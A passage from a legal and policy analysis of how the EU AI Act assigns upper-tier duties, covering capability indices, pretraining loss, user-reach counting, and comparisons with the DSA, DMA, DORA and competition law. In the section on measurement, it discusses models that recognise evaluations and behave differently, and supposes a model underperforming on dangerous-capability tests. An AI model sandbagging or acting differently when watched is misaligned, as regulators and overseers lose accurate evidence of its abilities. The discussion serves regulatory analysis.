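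A provider whose model is designated under the Act's Annex XIII has the upper tier's duties only from the day it learns of the designation. The Annex's criteria cover a model's reach as well as its capabilities. A model that enters the upper tier by any other route carries those duties from the day it met the condition, and the Commission can also fine a provider that failed to notify.

Suppose a model meets the condition on 1 March and the Commission decides on 1 September.

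| The Commission's decision | Duties begin | Duties end |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects the provider's rebuttal | 1 March | No express procedure |
| Accepts the rebuttal | 1 March | 1 September |
| Designates a model whose provider failed to notify | 1 March | No express procedure |
| Designates a model under Annex XIII | 1 September | After a successful reassessment, which the provider can request from the following 1 March |

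Backdating duties is fair to a provider that could check its own compute estimate and said nothing. If duties began only when the Commission noticed a model, providers would benefit from hiding their models. Backdating is harder to justify when the duties depend only on capability. A provider may learn in September that it should have been assessing systemic risks since March, because its model equalled rival models that it could not measure. If it has updated the model since then, it cannot go back and evaluate the March version.

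Designation under Annex XIII relieves a provider of having to observe the threshold, because the Commission notifies it. But it can leave the public at risk, because the provider of a dangerous model may have none of the upper-tier duties until the Commission finds the model, gathers evidence and decides to designate it.

For a frontier-level model below 10^25 FLOP, the provider's duties could arguably start on either of two dates. They could start automatically when the model has high-impact capabilities, or when the Commission designates the model for having equivalent capabilities. The second reading would fit the principle of legal certainty much better and would be consistent with the Commission's view that such a provider does not have to notify.

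A provider requesting reassessment must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision, and after a refusal it must wait another six months before asking again. Advances by other providers could be such a reason, and six months is a long time at the current pace of progress. Anthropic's best released model scored 169.9 on the company's index in June 2026, and by November its best score was 179.4.

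Article 52 gives this right only to providers of models that the Commission designated under Annex XIII. Providers of models that entered the upper tier through the compute presumption have no equivalent procedure. A model's training compute never falls, so the presumption continues to apply long after other models have overtaken it. The provider could informally ask the Commission to look again, or withdraw the model.

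### Why developers cannot be sure what their own models can do

Nobody can read a model's capabilities from its parameters, so developers give it tasks and score the results. The scores show only what the model did under particular conditions. They are not enough for a rebuttal, in which the provider has to show what the model cannot do.

Capability test results depend on "elicitation", the work of drawing out a model's abilities. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) describes this as improving a model's prompts, tools and scaffold (the software that lets it act in a series of steps). The study gives separate low- and high-elicitation forecasts for tests of software engineering, hacking and AI research, because one forecast could not describe both a quick trial and a determined effort. A provider hoping to leave the upper tier has a reason to prefer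 the quick trial, since less elicitation tends to produce lower scores.

A model's capability also depends on how much computation it uses per answer. On AIME, a mathematics competition often used to test models, using about 100 times as much computation per answer can raise a reasoning model's score from roughly 20% to 80% with no change to its parameters. If the provider tests at the lower setting and customers later pay for the higher one, the model could reach the frontier after release without further training, and the provider might not notice.

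People outside the company may also be better than its testers at eliciting a model's capabilities. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a commentary on Anthropic's 2024 model of that name, points out that evaluators with shallow access can miss dangerous capabilities that users eventually find, because users have more time and can use later techniques. The Commission asks providers to describe the tools they expect a model to use, but providers cannot list tools that don't exist yet.

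Many tests also become less informative as models improve. Understanding AI traces this for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. The practical ceiling is about 93%, because around 6.5% of the questions contain errors. Near that ceiling, a mediocre model and an excellent one get almost the same score. This makes a rebuttal harder for a provider, because its model appears to match the frontier on a saturated test.

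Harder tests also reach the limit of what they can measure. METR measures the length of the tasks that a model can complete. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks of "at least" 16 hours, near the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* discusses the consequence for companies whose safety policies depend on showing that a model's risks stay below some limit. Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, has warned in a request for proposals that capability evaluations are not on track to play the role expected of them in governance.

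A model may also recognise a test and behave differently. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about what a test is for. Those models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what most people would have guessed. In Anthropic's automated audits of misaligned behaviour, where lower scores are better, its smallest recent model scored 3.19 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. But Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being evaluated, so Kaplan treats the improvement as preliminary evidence, according to 机器之心.

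These findings concern how models behave and do not measure the size of any effect on ability scores, but the same mechanism could distort those scores. A model that performed worse whenever a task looked like a dangerous-capability test would appear to be safely behind the frontier, and its developer might report that in good faith.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

One response to unreliable tests is to combine many of them. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) uses many benchmarks to place models on a single scale. According to the notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, it relies on item response theory, which also lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. The method estimates the models' capabilities and the tests' difficulty together, so not every model has to take every test.

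In a standard form of the method, the expected score s of a model on a benchmark is

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Suppose D is 150 and a is 0.1. A model at 160 then scores 73% and one at 170 scores 88%, so the benchmark distinguishes them well. But a model at 190 scores 98.2% and one at 200 scores 99.3%. At that level, a few badly written questions could hide the ten-point difference.

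To estimate capability from a score, the formula runs in reverse:

C = D + (1/a) × ln(s / (1 − s)).

A perfect score makes the last term infinite, so whoever computes the index has to replace 100% with something slightly lower. In the example, replacing it with 99% gives the model a score of 196, and replacing it with 99.9% gives 219. Results on other benchmarks would bring the two estimates much closer together, but the choice would still affect the score. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, identified this weakness in the current version of the index.

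Barry's *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* describes a recent change of method that gives the index better-justified estimates of its uncertainty. A law that referred to a score of 170 would also have to specify which version of the index it meant, since a new method can change a model's score even when the model stays the same.

Anthropic's version of the index shows how much scores depend on the choice of tests. It covers about 300 models, most of them from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private. According to the *Epoch AI* notes, its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. Fable 5.1 scored 164 on Epoch AI's index and 174.6 on Anthropic's. For Fable 5.2, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give a public score of 174, while Anthropic's is 179.4. Fable 5.2 therefore gained 10 points over Fable 5.1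 on Epoch AI's index and 4.8 on Anthropic's, though Epoch AI's change of method may explain part of the difference.

The difference between two models' scores includes the error in both. If each score has a standard error of 2 points and the errors are independent, the difference has a standard error of √(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.8 points and a 95% interval of about 5.5 points either way. A developer whose model scored five points below the leader could not rule out that it had matched the leader. Three of the leading models of 2026, GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, spanned four points on the public index.

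### Pretraining loss and Kaplan's alternative

Kaplan's paper was a reply to OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different measure. He suggested that developers agree on limits to a model's perplexity, which measures how well it predicts the next piece of text, and not go past each limit until people had become better at understanding and monitoring AI. The log-perplexity of OpenAI's models has fallen from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8. If the logarithm is natural, a value of 0.76 means the model is on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.1 equally likely options.

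Log-perplexity, or pretraining loss, is attractive because it is not capped the way an exam score is, and because developers can measure it before the later stages of training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls it an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be, but objects to using it as the basis for a limit.

His main reason is that loss misses what a model learns from reinforcement learning. The report by 机器之心 gives the example of Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which all had a loss of 0.279 while their capability scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5. METR found in November 2026 that the loss of OpenAI's models had been falling about 4 to 10 times faster since the start of the year, without a comparable acceleration in capability scores. Nobody has a stable rate for converting between loss and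 capability scores.

Kaplan also argues that developers could easily make their loss look worse without losing anything their customers care about, for instance by changing how training winds down or adding a second training objective. If a limit applied only to pretraining, developers would also have a reason to use smaller base models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which he thinks is riskier because flaws in the reward can produce misaligned behaviour.

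Kaplan proposes keeping loss as an early warning and tracking other measures alongside it, including a combined capability index measured after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies and test unreleased models, and developers would wait some days before using a new model to build its successor. He offers these measures as a way for the leading companies to control their pace, and a law that binds hundreds of providers would have to meet different requirements.

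### Could either measure be a legal trigger?

The Commission could use one of these measures without new legislation, because Article 51 lets it add benchmarks and indicators through delegated acts. Loss would be the harder of the two to use. The reported losses of 0.237 for Fable 5.2 and 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra can't be meaningfully compared, because the companies measured them on different text. OpenAI used its own codebase. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi adds that models also divide text into tokens differently, which changes the result. Microsoft's AI chief has made the same complaint about comparing companies' scores, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

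A regulator could fix much of this by measuring loss on a secret collection of text, per character instead of per token. That measure would still rank GPT-4.5 ahead of the more capable o3. Loss is more useful as evidence, particularly for a provider that must forecast its benchmark results before training ends.

An index measured on the finished model comes closer to what the Act is about. Kaplan also considers it harder to manipulate, because a developer that wants a lower score has to sell a worse product or lie. This seems too optimistic for a legal threshold, because a developer could also test its model with poor prompts, few tools and little computation per answer, then sell it to customers who use it properly. In its own comparison, Anthropic tested Claude models at their best internal settings and OpenAI's at their public ones, which may account for some of the three-point gap between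 Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. A legal index would need fixed settings or an independent tester, preferably both.

The threshold would also need to be a fixed number. If it were "within five points of the best model", it would change whenever a rival released a better one, and providers would again have to guess which model counts as the best. The Commission could instead publish a score, say 170 on a named version of the index, and apply it to every model notified in the following six months. A provider whose model scored 168 would still be unsure of the model's true capability, but it would know the threshold. The law could also let providers rely on the tester's result, much as the Commission lets them act on their compute estimates.

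The score should create only a presumption. A single number hides differences between fields, so a model that is exceptional at biology and poor at everything else could score below the threshold, and the Commission would have to designate it individually. The index also could not replace the compute threshold, because providers must notify the Commission before there is a model to test. It would be most useful after notification, for deciding which models can leave the upper tier and for giving older models the way out that Article 52 does not provide.

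## Duties that depend on how many others use a product

The AI Act also lets the European Commission place a model in the upper tier because many people and firms use it. A developer can retest its model or recalculate its compute, but it does not control who adopts the model, and other companies may hold the only records of who uses it.

### The reach criteria in Annex XIII

Annex XIII of the Act lists seven criteria for the Commission to consider before it designates a model. Five cover the model's parameters, training data, compute, forms of input and output, and test results. The other two concern its reach. One is the model's impact on the EU's internal market, which the law presumes to be high once the model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. The other is the number of registered end users, for which the Annex gives no figure. *General-Purpose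 AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, examines how both could be measured.

A model that passes 10,000 business users is presumed to have market impact, but this triggers no duties unless the European Commission designates the model. The Commission's guidelines do not list reach among the conditions that require a provider to notify it, so providers do not have to count their business users for this purpose. A provider may still want to count them, because the upper-tier duties apply as soon as it learns of a designation, leaving no time to prepare.

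Röttger and colleagues argue that wide use creates risks of its own. A chatbot that has a slight political slant or tends to repeat stereotypes may influence each user only a little, but the effects add up across millions of people, even if the model isn't especially capable. Röttger and colleagues expect these harms to be less severe than those from dangerous capabilities, but think the harms are almost certainly occurring already.

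It is unclear whether popularity alone could put a mediocre model in the upper tier. The Act's definition of systemic risk suggests not, because the risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, and a mediocre model lacks those capabilities. Recital 111 suggests that it could, because it treats significant market impact due to reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities. Recitals help courts interpret a law but cannot override its articles, so the Commission could more easily defend designating a widely used model if the model were also close to the frontier.

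### What a developer can count

The Act does not define a "registered business user", so a bank with 3,000 employee accounts could count as one user or 3,000, and a freelance translator with a personal subscription might not count.

A developer that sells its model directly has the best records. It knows which businesses have accounts, where they are established and which models they use. But it may not know which businesses to count. Suppose it has 14,000 business customers in the EU and offers them six models, and only 800 have tried the newest. If a model is "available" to every business that could select it, the newest model passes the 10,000 threshold on its first day. If only businesses that have used it count, it is far below the threshold.

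Röttger and colleagues prefer a measure of use, such as the number of users who send a particular model more than a set number of requests in a month. The minimum should be above one, so that people who try a model once don't count. This measure works well for a developer's own chatbot but less well for an API, because a customer that builds an app for two million people appears in the developer's records as a single account.

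When cloud platforms resell a model, as Amazon's Bedrock does with Anthropic's Claude models, the developer also cannot see many of its business users. Suppose a developer has 6,000 business users of its own, one cloud platform has 7,000 for the same model, and a second platform has 5,000. If no business uses more than one channel, the total is 18,000. If the largest group includes every business in the other two, the total is only 7,000. Even if both platforms shared their totals, the developer could not tell whether it was above or below 10,000, because it would need their customer lists to remove the duplicates.

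The wording about availability could make this calculation unnecessary. If a model counts as available to every business that can select it from a cloud platform's catalogue, a listing on a large platform might satisfy the presumption immediately. Almost every commercially successful model would then be presumed to have a high market impact, and the criterion would do little to distinguish between them.

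A developer that publishes its model's parameters can count the users of any service it runs itself, but not the companies that run copies on their own machines. Download figures are a poor substitute, because one company may download a model once and serve 50,000 customers with it, while another's automated testing system downloads the same files every night. Röttger and colleagues also reject "likes", search volumes and press coverage, because none of these measures how many people in the EU use a model in a given month. Surveys would not help much either, since people generally know that they use ChatGPT but not which model or version they are using.

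| How users get the model | What the developer can count | What it cannot count |
|---|---|---|
| Directly from the developer | Business accounts, their countries and the models they use | People who use its customers' products |
| Through cloud platforms | Its own customers, and any totals the platforms share | Businesses that appear on more than one list |
| By copying published parameters | Users of its own service, and some downloads | Companies running their own copies, and those companies' users |

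Röttger and colleagues propose collecting the figures from the companies that host a model, whether or not they developed it. Each host above a certain size would report its users per model every month, and the authority would add up the reports. Röttger and colleagues expect hundreds of hosts to report, and suggest treating reach as relevant only when a model has millions of users. The totals would count some people twice, which they consider negligible. Double counting may be negligible among millions of individuals, but it could more than double the number of businesses in the example above.

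The study leaves open whether the Act allows the Commission to require such reports. Under the Act, the Commission can request information from the provider of the model, so it could ask a developer for customer figures that only a cloud company has.

### When a customer brings a model into the EU

A single customer can also change a developer's legal position. Suppose a Canadian developer licenses its model to an Australian company, which builds it into a translation app and starts selling the app in Spain. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the model is then on the EU market and the Canadian developer is its provider. The Australian company becomes the provider instead if the developer has excluded the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way" and the exclusion covers building the model into systems intended for the EU.

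Without an exclusion, the developer might learn of the Spanish launch from a news article. By then it could have missed a deadline, because a provider outside the EU normally has to appoint a representative there before its model enters the market. When a customer chooses the launch date, the developer can be sure of meeting that deadline only by appointing a representative in advance, even though it may never need one.

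A developer whose licence excludes the European market can rely on that contract instead of tracking its customers' sales, but it gives up some European business. The customer takes on the provider's duties and can read the licence before it launches. If it gets the model through an intermediary, however, it may never see the original terms.

Two licences show how much the wording matters. By its terms, Tencent's licence for its Hunyuan models does not apply in the European Union, and it forbids use of the models outside the permitted territory. This appears to be the kind of exclusion the Commission means. Meta's Llama 4 terms grant people and companies based in the EU no rights in its multimodal models, which process images as well as text. But the terms allow European end users to use products that contain those models, so an American company could still sell such a product in Europe.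 Under the Commission's wording, Meta has probably not excluded the EU market.

Even a clear clause may not be enough for a model that anyone can download. The Commission lists uploading a model to a public repository for download in the EU as an example of placing it on the market. Its guidelines do not explain whether a prohibition in the licence keeps the model from counting as placed on the market if the download still works, or if the developer knows that customers ignore the prohibition. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) notes that the Commission's separate guidelines on high-risk AI systems discuss the limitations of relying on terms of use alone. A cautious developer would also block downloads from the EU and act on breaches it discovers.

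### Zalando and the 45 million threshold

The EU has more experience of counting users under the Digital Services Act (DSA), its law on online platforms and search engines. Services publish their user numbers every six months, and the Commission designates those with at least 45 million average monthly active recipients in the EU, about a tenth of the population, as "very large" platforms or search engines. Stricter duties start four months after the Commission notifies the company, and they include assessing systemic risks every year and paying for independent audits.

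The German fashion retailer Zalando was the first company to challenge a designation. It sells its own goods and those of other sellers on the same website, but only selling for others makes it an online platform under the DSA. The Commission counted all of its roughly 83 million monthly users. Zalando argued that only about 30 million should count, because other sellers accounted for a little over a third of the value of its sales.

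The General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, ruled against Zalando in September 2025. The DSA counts people who are exposed to other sellers' information, whether or not they buy anything, so the value of sales was the wrong measure. Zalando also could not identify the people who had seen only its own offers. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal against the designation* (2025), a product that both Zalando and another company sold had a single page, and customers learned who the seller was only after choosing details such as the size. The General Court therefore let the Commission presume that all 83 million had seen other sellers' offers too. To get below 45 million, Zalando would have had to show that more than 38 million of them had seen only its own offers.

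Zalando also argued that the DSA's counting rules were too imprecise for legal certainty, pointing out that some users refuse cookies and that bots generate some visits. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's digest of the judgment, a company may sometimes have to overestimate its users, but it may not underestimate them. It can include bots or count one person twice if avoiding this would require more tracking, but it cannot leave out real people because they refused cookies.

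Leaving unavoidable duplicates in the count makes it workable but biases it upwards. If a platform has 42 million real users and duplicates add 10%, it reports 46.2 million and exceeds the threshold. The Commission's approach to training compute doesn't have this bias, because developers act on their best estimate.

The DSA allows the Commission to set a counting method in a delegated act, but the Commission had not done so when it designated Zalando. Kroet (2025) explained in *Zalando’s legal case to spark EU Commission online platform headache* that companies' figures could therefore differ. Zalando's chief executive, quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, complained that the Commission had judged his company by its visitors and other companies by their users.

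The Court did not accept that the DSA breached legal certainty by failing to set a method for counting users. As A&L Goodbody's *Zalando v Commission* (2025) explains, the DSA leaves each company to choose a reliable method suited to its service. The Court also considered it irrelevant that another EU law, the Digital Markets Act, gives much fuller instructions for counting users. If other platforms were counting too few people, the Court thought this suggested a problem with their compliance, not with the DSA.

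The ruling is hard on companies that do not know their user numbers, but Zalando had designed the website that made its users difficult to separate. It could have recorded which offers each visitor saw, or displayed other sellers' goods on separate pages. A developer that sells an AI model through its own app is in a similar position. Presuming that a developer had every possible user would be much harder to justify if its model ran on other companies' computers.

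Zalando appealed to the Court of Justice on 13 November 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's *Zalando filed appeal before Court of Justice of the European Union* lists the judgment as under appeal. MLex's *Zalando appeal of platform classification published in EU Official Journal* (2026) reports six grounds, including legal certainty and a claim that the General Court reversed the burden of proof.

### Who may decide how to count

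A week after the Zalando judgment, the same court ruled on user counts that the Commission had produced itself. Very large platforms pay an annual fee towards the cost of their supervision, in proportion to their number of users. For 2023, the Commission used data from the analytics companies SensorTower and Similarweb and applied one method to every service. Meta and TikTok challenged the resulting fees.

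In *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025), the General Court of the European Union agreed that the Commission had good reasons to use a common method for counting users, because the companies counted in different ways and the Commission lacked some of their data. The Court also accepted that the Commission could use other sources instead of the companies' reports. But the Commission had put the method in an annex to its individual fee decisions, when the DSA required a delegated act. It therefore had not consulted national experts or given the European Parliament and the Council a chance to object. The Court annulled the decisions but kept their effects in place for up to 12 months after the judgment became final, so that the Commission could correct the procedure without first refunding the fees. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Digital Services Act* (2025) confirms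 the same outcome for Meta's Facebook and Instagram.

The Court did not settle whether the analytics companies' figures were fair. Tar and Newman (2025), in *Meta, TikTok win on DSA fees; EU judges leave methodology dispute unresolved*, describe the platforms' wins as procedural. The Court also did not need to decide TikTok's argument that the method discriminated between platforms.

An estimate that is good enough for dividing a fee may be too inaccurate for a threshold. A platform's share of the total is

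its users / all platforms' users.

The Court noted that the fee depends on the services' relative user numbers. If the method overstates every platform's users by 20%, each platform's share stays the same. But a platform with 40 million users would appear to have 48 million, which is above the 45 million threshold. The Commission therefore has good reason not to reuse such estimates for designations without checking their absolute accuracy.

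The Zalando and TikTok rulings can be reconciled because the DSA says that the Commission *may* adopt a method for designations but *must* adopt one for fees. A company can therefore be required to count its users without an official method, but the Commission cannot impose a method without following the proper procedure. The AI Act also allows, but does not require, the Commission to specify and update the criteria in Annex XIII by delegated act, so a developer that complained about the vague reach criteria would probably get the same answer as Zalando.

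### ChatGPT under the DSA

OpenAI reported an average of about 120 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search feature in the EU for the six months to September 2025, almost three times the DSA's threshold. At the end of 2025, the Commission was still assessing whether to designate it. The main difficulty was classification, because the DSA covers search engines and platforms, and much of what people do with ChatGPT fits neither category. A person may ask for a poem, a translation and a web search in the same conversation. OpenAI is in a better position than Zalando was because it counts search users separately, but even that count is well above the threshold.

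A designation now has consequences under the AI Act too. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) reports that since July 2026 the AI Office has supervised AI systems that are, or are part of, a very large platform or search engine. With some exceptions, the Office also supervises systems whose developer made the underlying model, so it would generally supervise ChatGPT even without a designation. The DSA threshold matters more for a platform that builds a chatbot on another company's model. If its audience grows past 45 million, a designation could move the chatbot from national supervision to the AI Office.

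### The Digital Markets Act and cloud services

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) imposes rules on "gatekeepers", large companies that control an important route between businesses and consumers. It presumes that a service is such a route if the service has at least 45 million monthly active end users and 10,000 yearly active business users in the EU. If the service has met both figures in each of the last three financial years, the DMA also presumes that the company's position is entrenched. The company must also have at least EUR 7.5 billion of annual turnover in the EU or a market value of at least EUR 75 billion. A company that meets these thresholds has two months to notify the Commission.

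The DMA and Annex XIII of the AI Act both set a threshold of 10,000, but the DMA defines its threshold better. It counts businesses that are active over a year, and one of its annexes defines activity for each type of service. In an online marketplace, for example, a business with an account counts only if it lists something for sale.

Even with these definitions, a company has to know which of its users are businesses. On Facebook Marketplace, for example, both private individuals and traders sell goods. The Commission designated the service in 2023, and Meta then took steps to stop businesses from selling to consumers there. In April 2025 the Commission withdrew the designation after finding that Marketplace had fewer than 10,000 business users in 2024. Meta could reduce this number because it ran the service and could remove accounts, but the developer of an openly published model has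 no comparable control.

A company that meets the DMA's thresholds can rebut the presumption that it is a gatekeeper only with arguments that "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission applies the same standard to providers of AI models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, argued that it earned little in the EU and owed most of its market value to its Chinese business. In July 2024 the General Court rejected that argument, finding that ByteDance's global value reflected its financial strength and the potential of its European users.

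Cloud services fit these thresholds poorly. Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure rent computing power and software mainly to organisations. A hospital group's booking system might run on Azure and serve two million patients who have no Microsoft account and don't know the system uses Azure. The DMA's annex counts people as end users of a cloud service if they engage with it in return for some kind of payment, which probably excludes the patients. A cloud service can therefore have far fewer than 45 million end users even if much of the economy depends on it.

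If the annex included the patients, Microsoft would have to get patient counts from the hospitals and similar counts from thousands of other customers, then make sure each person was counted only once. The DMA avoids this by letting the Commission designate a company below the thresholds after a market investigation. In November 2025 the Commission opened such investigations into both cloud services, and a third into whether the DMA's obligations suit the cloud market. AI models sold through an API raise the same problem, because the developer's customers are mostly businesses and the people affected are those businesses' customers.

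### How financial regulators measure reliance on a supplier

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, instead collects the missing data from customers. DORA is meant to keep banks, insurers and other financial firms running when their technology fails. It puts "critical" providers, meaning suppliers that the financial sector depends on heavily, under direct EU oversight.

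The authorities consider, among other things, how many financial firms rely on a supplier, how large those firms' assets are, whether they use it for critical functions, and how easily they could replace it. One way to express the first factor is

share = firms in a category that rely on the supplier / all firms in that category.

A supplier knows its direct customers and could find out how many banks there are in the EU. But it may not know which banks use its service for something critical, because each bank decides for itself what is critical. It may also have indirect customers it doesn't know about, if another technology company has built the supplier's service into a product for banks.

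Unlike market shares, these shares can add up to more than 100%. If all 100 banks in a country depend on both a cloud company and a payments company, each supplier has a share of 100%. No one could tell this from total market sales or from either supplier's revenue.

DORA requires each financial firm to keep a register of its contracts with technology suppliers. The register must mark the contracts that support critical or important functions and include relevant subcontractors. National supervisors collect the registers and pass them to the three European Supervisory Authorities, which cover banking, insurance and securities markets. These authorities can compare thousands of registers to see how much the financial sector relies on each supplier.

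The supplier learns the result when the authorities send it their assessment, and it has six weeks to respond before they make a final decision. If they designate it, oversight begins within a month of the notice. In November 2025 the authorities published their first list of designated suppliers, which named 19 companies, including the European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A supplier that wants certainty earlier can ask to be designated.

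DORA has solved the problem of access better than the problem of accuracy. In a 2024 trial, about 1,000 financial firms submitted registers, and only 6.5% of the registers passed all 116 data checks. Half of the rest failed fewer than five, so many of the errors were probably easy to correct. Still, if two banks record the same supplier under different names, the authorities may underestimate how many firms rely on it.

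The same approach would work well for AI models resold through cloud platforms, because the authority could recognise a business that appeared on several lists. But financial firms already had supervisors and reporting systems before DORA, while most businesses that use AI have neither. Asking all of them to register their models would be a heavy burden just to find out whether one developer had 10,000 business users. Collecting the data from cloud platforms, as Röttger and colleagues suggest, would involve far fewer companies.

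### Licences with a user limit

Developers also write user thresholds into their own licences. Meta's licence for Llama 4 is free for most companies, but a company needs separate permission if its products and those of its affiliates had more than 700 million monthly active users in the calendar month before the model's release. This threshold is unusually easy to observe, because the company counts its own users and that month is already over when it decides whether to use the model. A start-up that reaches 700 million users later does not cross the threshold, because only that month counts.

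The limit affects only a handful of companies, but it can make a model's provider lose the AI Act's open-source exemption, whether or not any company has ever exceeded it. The European Commission's guidelines list a requirement for extra licensing above a certain number of users among the terms that disqualify a licence. They also treat charging for use above a certain scale as monetisation, which is a separate ground for losing the exemption.

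This changes little for Meta's largest models, because upper-tier models do not qualify for the exemption under any licence. It could matter more to a small firm that retrains a smaller Llama model. If the firm uses enough compute to become a provider and publishes the result under Meta's terms, it cannot claim the open-source exemption. It would have to document its changes because of a clause about companies with 700 million users, even if it had only a few hundred users and charged them nothing.

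Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2, a Chinese model released in 2025, lets companies of any size use the model, but a commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than USD 20 million in monthly revenue, must display the model's name prominently. The Commission accepts licences that require users to credit the developer, but rejects usage restrictions that depend on the number of users. Moonshot's condition requires credit, but only above a certain scale. The licence probably still qualifies, because the condition prevents nobody from using the model, but the guidelines do not settle the question. Unlike Meta's limit, this condition continues to apply as a product grows, so a company has to keep counting its users for as long as it uses the model.

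## Market-share safe harbours in competition law

EU competition law automatically protects a company's distribution contract or technology licence only if the company's market share is within a set limit, and the company cannot calculate that share without knowing other companies' sales. Legislators have changed which sales count and how long a company keeps its protection after exceeding a limit, partly because companies complained that they could not find the figures.

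### The ban on restrictive agreements and its exemption

Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies that may affect trade between member states and that have the object or effect of restricting competition. Two manufacturers that agree on their prices break this rule. A manufacturer that gives one retailer the sole right to sell its goods in a region may also break it, because other shops there can no longer compete to sell that brand. An agreement that breaches the article is void, and the Commission can fine each company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

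Some restrictions also help customers. A retailer may be willing to train its staff and advertise a new product only if the shop next door cannot immediately undercut it. Article 101(3) therefore exempts an agreement that meets four conditions:

- It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
- Consumers get a fair share of the benefit.
- It contains no restriction that is unnecessary for achieving the benefit.
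- It does not let the companies eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products.

Until a reform took effect in 2004, companies could notify an agreement to the European Commission and ask for an individual exemption or a "comfort letter", an informal assurance. The Commission's *Evaluation of Commission Regulation (EU) N° 316/2014* (2024), a review of its rules on technology licences, explains that companies now have to assess their own agreements. They first ask whether an agreement restricts competition and, if it does, whether its benefits satisfy the four conditions for exemption. A company that relies on the exemption has to prove that it applies, and an authority or court may disagree years after the company signed.

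A block exemption is a regulation that exempts a whole category of agreements, on the presumption that those meeting its conditions also satisfy Article 101(3). One condition is usually a limit on market share, a rough measure of market power. If customers can easily turn to other suppliers, a restriction agreed between two companies does less harm. Another condition is that the agreement contains no "hardcore" restrictions, such as fixing the prices that a partner charges its customers. Such restrictions remove the exemption however small the companies are.

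Companies told researchers working for the European Commission that checking a technology licence against the block exemption took between a quarter of a day and six days of a legal expert's time. Some thought the cost without the exemption would be 10 to 1,000 times higher. These estimates vary too widely to be of much use as a measurement, but they suggest that companies value the exemption despite the work of calculating market shares.

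### The 30% limits for supplier and buyer

Regulation (EU) 2022/720, the vertical regulation, covers agreements between companies at different levels of a supply chain, such as a manufacturer and a shop. Its safe harbour applies only if the supplier has no more than 30% of the market on which it sells the goods and the buyer has no more than 30% of the market on which it buys them.

Suppose a manufacturer of running shoes makes a chain of sports shops its only retailer in a country. Retailers there buy EUR 100 million of running shoes a year, including EUR 24 million from this manufacturer. The chain buys EUR 15 million from all its suppliers. The manufacturer's share is 24% and the chain's is 15%, so the agreement is within both limits.

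The manufacturer knows it sold EUR 24 million of shoes and how many went to the chain. It does not know what the chain bought from other manufacturers, but it can ask, or the contract can require the chain to report a figure every year. Neither company has the records behind the EUR 100 million, and they cannot simply ask their rivals, because competitors that exchange confidential sales data may breach Article 101.

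If a share starts at or below 30% and later rises above it, the agreement stays exempt for the two calendar years after the year in which this first happened. This grace period gives the companies time to change the agreement or assess it individually.

### What the market is and what rivals sell

A company's share of a market is

its own sales / (its own sales + its rivals' sales of competing products).

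A company knows its own sales, but to calculate its market share it also needs the market's total sales. To find that total, it has to decide which products compete with its own and then find out how much of them other companies sold.

The choice of market can matter more than any error in the sales figures. Suppose a company sells EUR 12 million of oat drinks a year:

| Market | Total sales | Company's share |
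|---|---|---|
| Oat drinks | EUR 30 million | 40% |
| All plant-based drinks | EUR 60 million | 20% |
| Plant-based drinks and cow's milk | EUR 400 million | 3% |

Competition authorities define a market by asking which products customers regard as interchangeable, given their characteristics, prices and intended use. In a common test, they suppose that a single company sold all oat drinks and raised the price by 5 to 10%. If enough customers would switch to soya or almond drinks to make the increase unprofitable, the market includes those drinks too. The authorities ask similar questions about geography, because the same company could have 40% of sales in Belgium and 4% in the EU as a whole.

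A small company seldom has the data to run this test, and a court may later reject its answer. In *United Brands v Commission* (1978), the company argued that bananas were in the same market as other fresh fruit, which would have made its market share much smaller. The Court of Justice held that bananas were a separate market, partly because very young, old and sick people depend on them, and that United Brands had a 40 to 45% share of it. The case concerned abuse of a dominant position, but companies have to define markets for a block exemption in much the same way.

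Once the market is clear, a company can often manage without exact figures for its rivals. If its own sales are S and its rivals' are R, its share is at or below 30% when

R ≥ (7/3) × S.

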